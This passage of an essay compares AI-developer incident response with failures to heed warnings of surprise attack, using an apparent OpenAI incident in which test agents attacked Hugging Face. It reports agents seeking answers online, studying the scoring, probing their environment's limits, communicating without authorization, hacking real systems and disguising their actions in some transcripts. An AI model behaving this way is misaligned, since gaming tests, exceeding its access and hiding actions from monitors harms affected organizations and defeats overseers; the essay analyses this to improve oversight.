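Then somebody has to confirm that the runs have stopped. The War Department received Short's reply about sabotage and never compared it with Marshall's order. OpenAI's records contain a milder example. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the attack had stopped. Six days later the company found and closed one more version, which was handling little traffic. In the invented case, a second person should check the systems directly for activity at three o'clock instead of relying on the officer's message that she has sent the command.

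Warnings to outsiders need the same confirmation. An email to a public inbox is a poor way to reach somebody who must act within hours, and OpenAI could have telephoned when it got no reply. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, has said that software weaknesses used to be exploited about two and a half years after they were discovered, and that the gap is now about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, checking the inbox once a day is too slow.

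Exercises show whether these measures work before a real warning arrives. Cyber Daily reports that cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Australia, advise organizations to test their response plans and train their teams in advance. A company could plant a harmless file in the shared folder without telling the duty officer, and time how long the runs take to stop. It should do this at weekends, because the June alert, the July crash and the start of the attack on Hugging Face all fell on Saturdays, and the alert that finally led to the discovery came on a Sunday. A company and a government agency could also practise together, in the spirit of Wirtz's advice to agree beforehand on who will receive a warning and act on it. A single test email to Services Australia would have revealed the 36-hour delay.

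### Where the analogy with surprise attack fails

A government that ignores a warning of attack endangers its own country, but a developer that ignores an alert may mainly endanger other people. If only a tenth of the loss in the invented example fell on the company, its thresholds would all rise tenfold, to 12.5% for pausing the flagged run, 75% for pausing everything and 200% for warning outsiders. It would not respond to the first alert. At 33% it would pause only the flagged run and its neighbours, and no evidence could make it worthwhile to warn anyone outside. The company could reach these decisions even if it read the evidence correctly and trusted its monitor.

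The developer bears the costs of stopping. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after the attack and described significant costs and delays to its research. An intelligence service may shade its estimates to please a president, but it does not usually lose money when he acts on them. OpenAI also decides what the monitors look for, who sees their results and how much investigators may publish. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's account. METR acknowledged that its concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

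Penalties can move some of the loss back to the company, but they also give it a reason to hide a breach. HeadTopics reports that Australian companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce that incentive. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, another large developer, told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic said that it would already notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner." Having the warning and the decision in one company also has an advantage, because the person who sees the alert can stop the run, if the company allows it, without having to persuade a distant president.

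Evidence about AI systems can be much better than evidence about an enemy's plans, because a developer can rerun a test with only one condition changed, which nobody can do with a battle like Midway. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This comes close to directly measuring how much harm a precaution averts, which no general staff has ever been able to do. A developer might also resolve Handel's paradox by letting a copy of a paused run continue in complete isolation to see whether the alarm was real.

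Measurement still has limits. METR's investigators read the agents' private reasoning, but there was so much of it that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they called often unreliable. The agents' intentions also evidently remain hard to determine even when the agents write them down. OpenAI identified attempts to look up answers online as a primary driver of the attack, while METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes agents studying the scoring.

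The agents also interfered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small passages in which an agent disguised its actions. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. Egypt disguised an invasion as an exercise because it knew what Israel was watching. Any monitor that agents know about may lose some of its value in the same way, although these agents had no plan to deceive a defender about an attack.

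After the 11 July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents' attempts to probe the limits of their environment had become more common over one training run, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. Unauthorized communication between agents had also increased. No enemy had chosen the date of the attack, and a developer waiting for signs of an imminent attack would miss a gradual increase like this. A developer could instead set a limit on the rate of such behaviour and stop training when the rate exceeds it. OpenAI says it is setting severity-based thresholds for intervention during training.

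AI developers also have no enemy they might provoke by acting on a warning. Fear of provocation may have held back Stalin in 1941 and Israel's leaders in 1973. Pausing a test mainly loses time, so a developer can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a general who must call up an army.

Surprise attacks are so rare that a defence ministry would need generations to learn how reliable its alarms are. AI developers could learn this within months because incidents are now frequent. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. But developers would be learning mostly from small incidents, and a monitor with a good record of catching agents that cheat in tests may do poorly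 on more dangerous behaviour that has never occurred.
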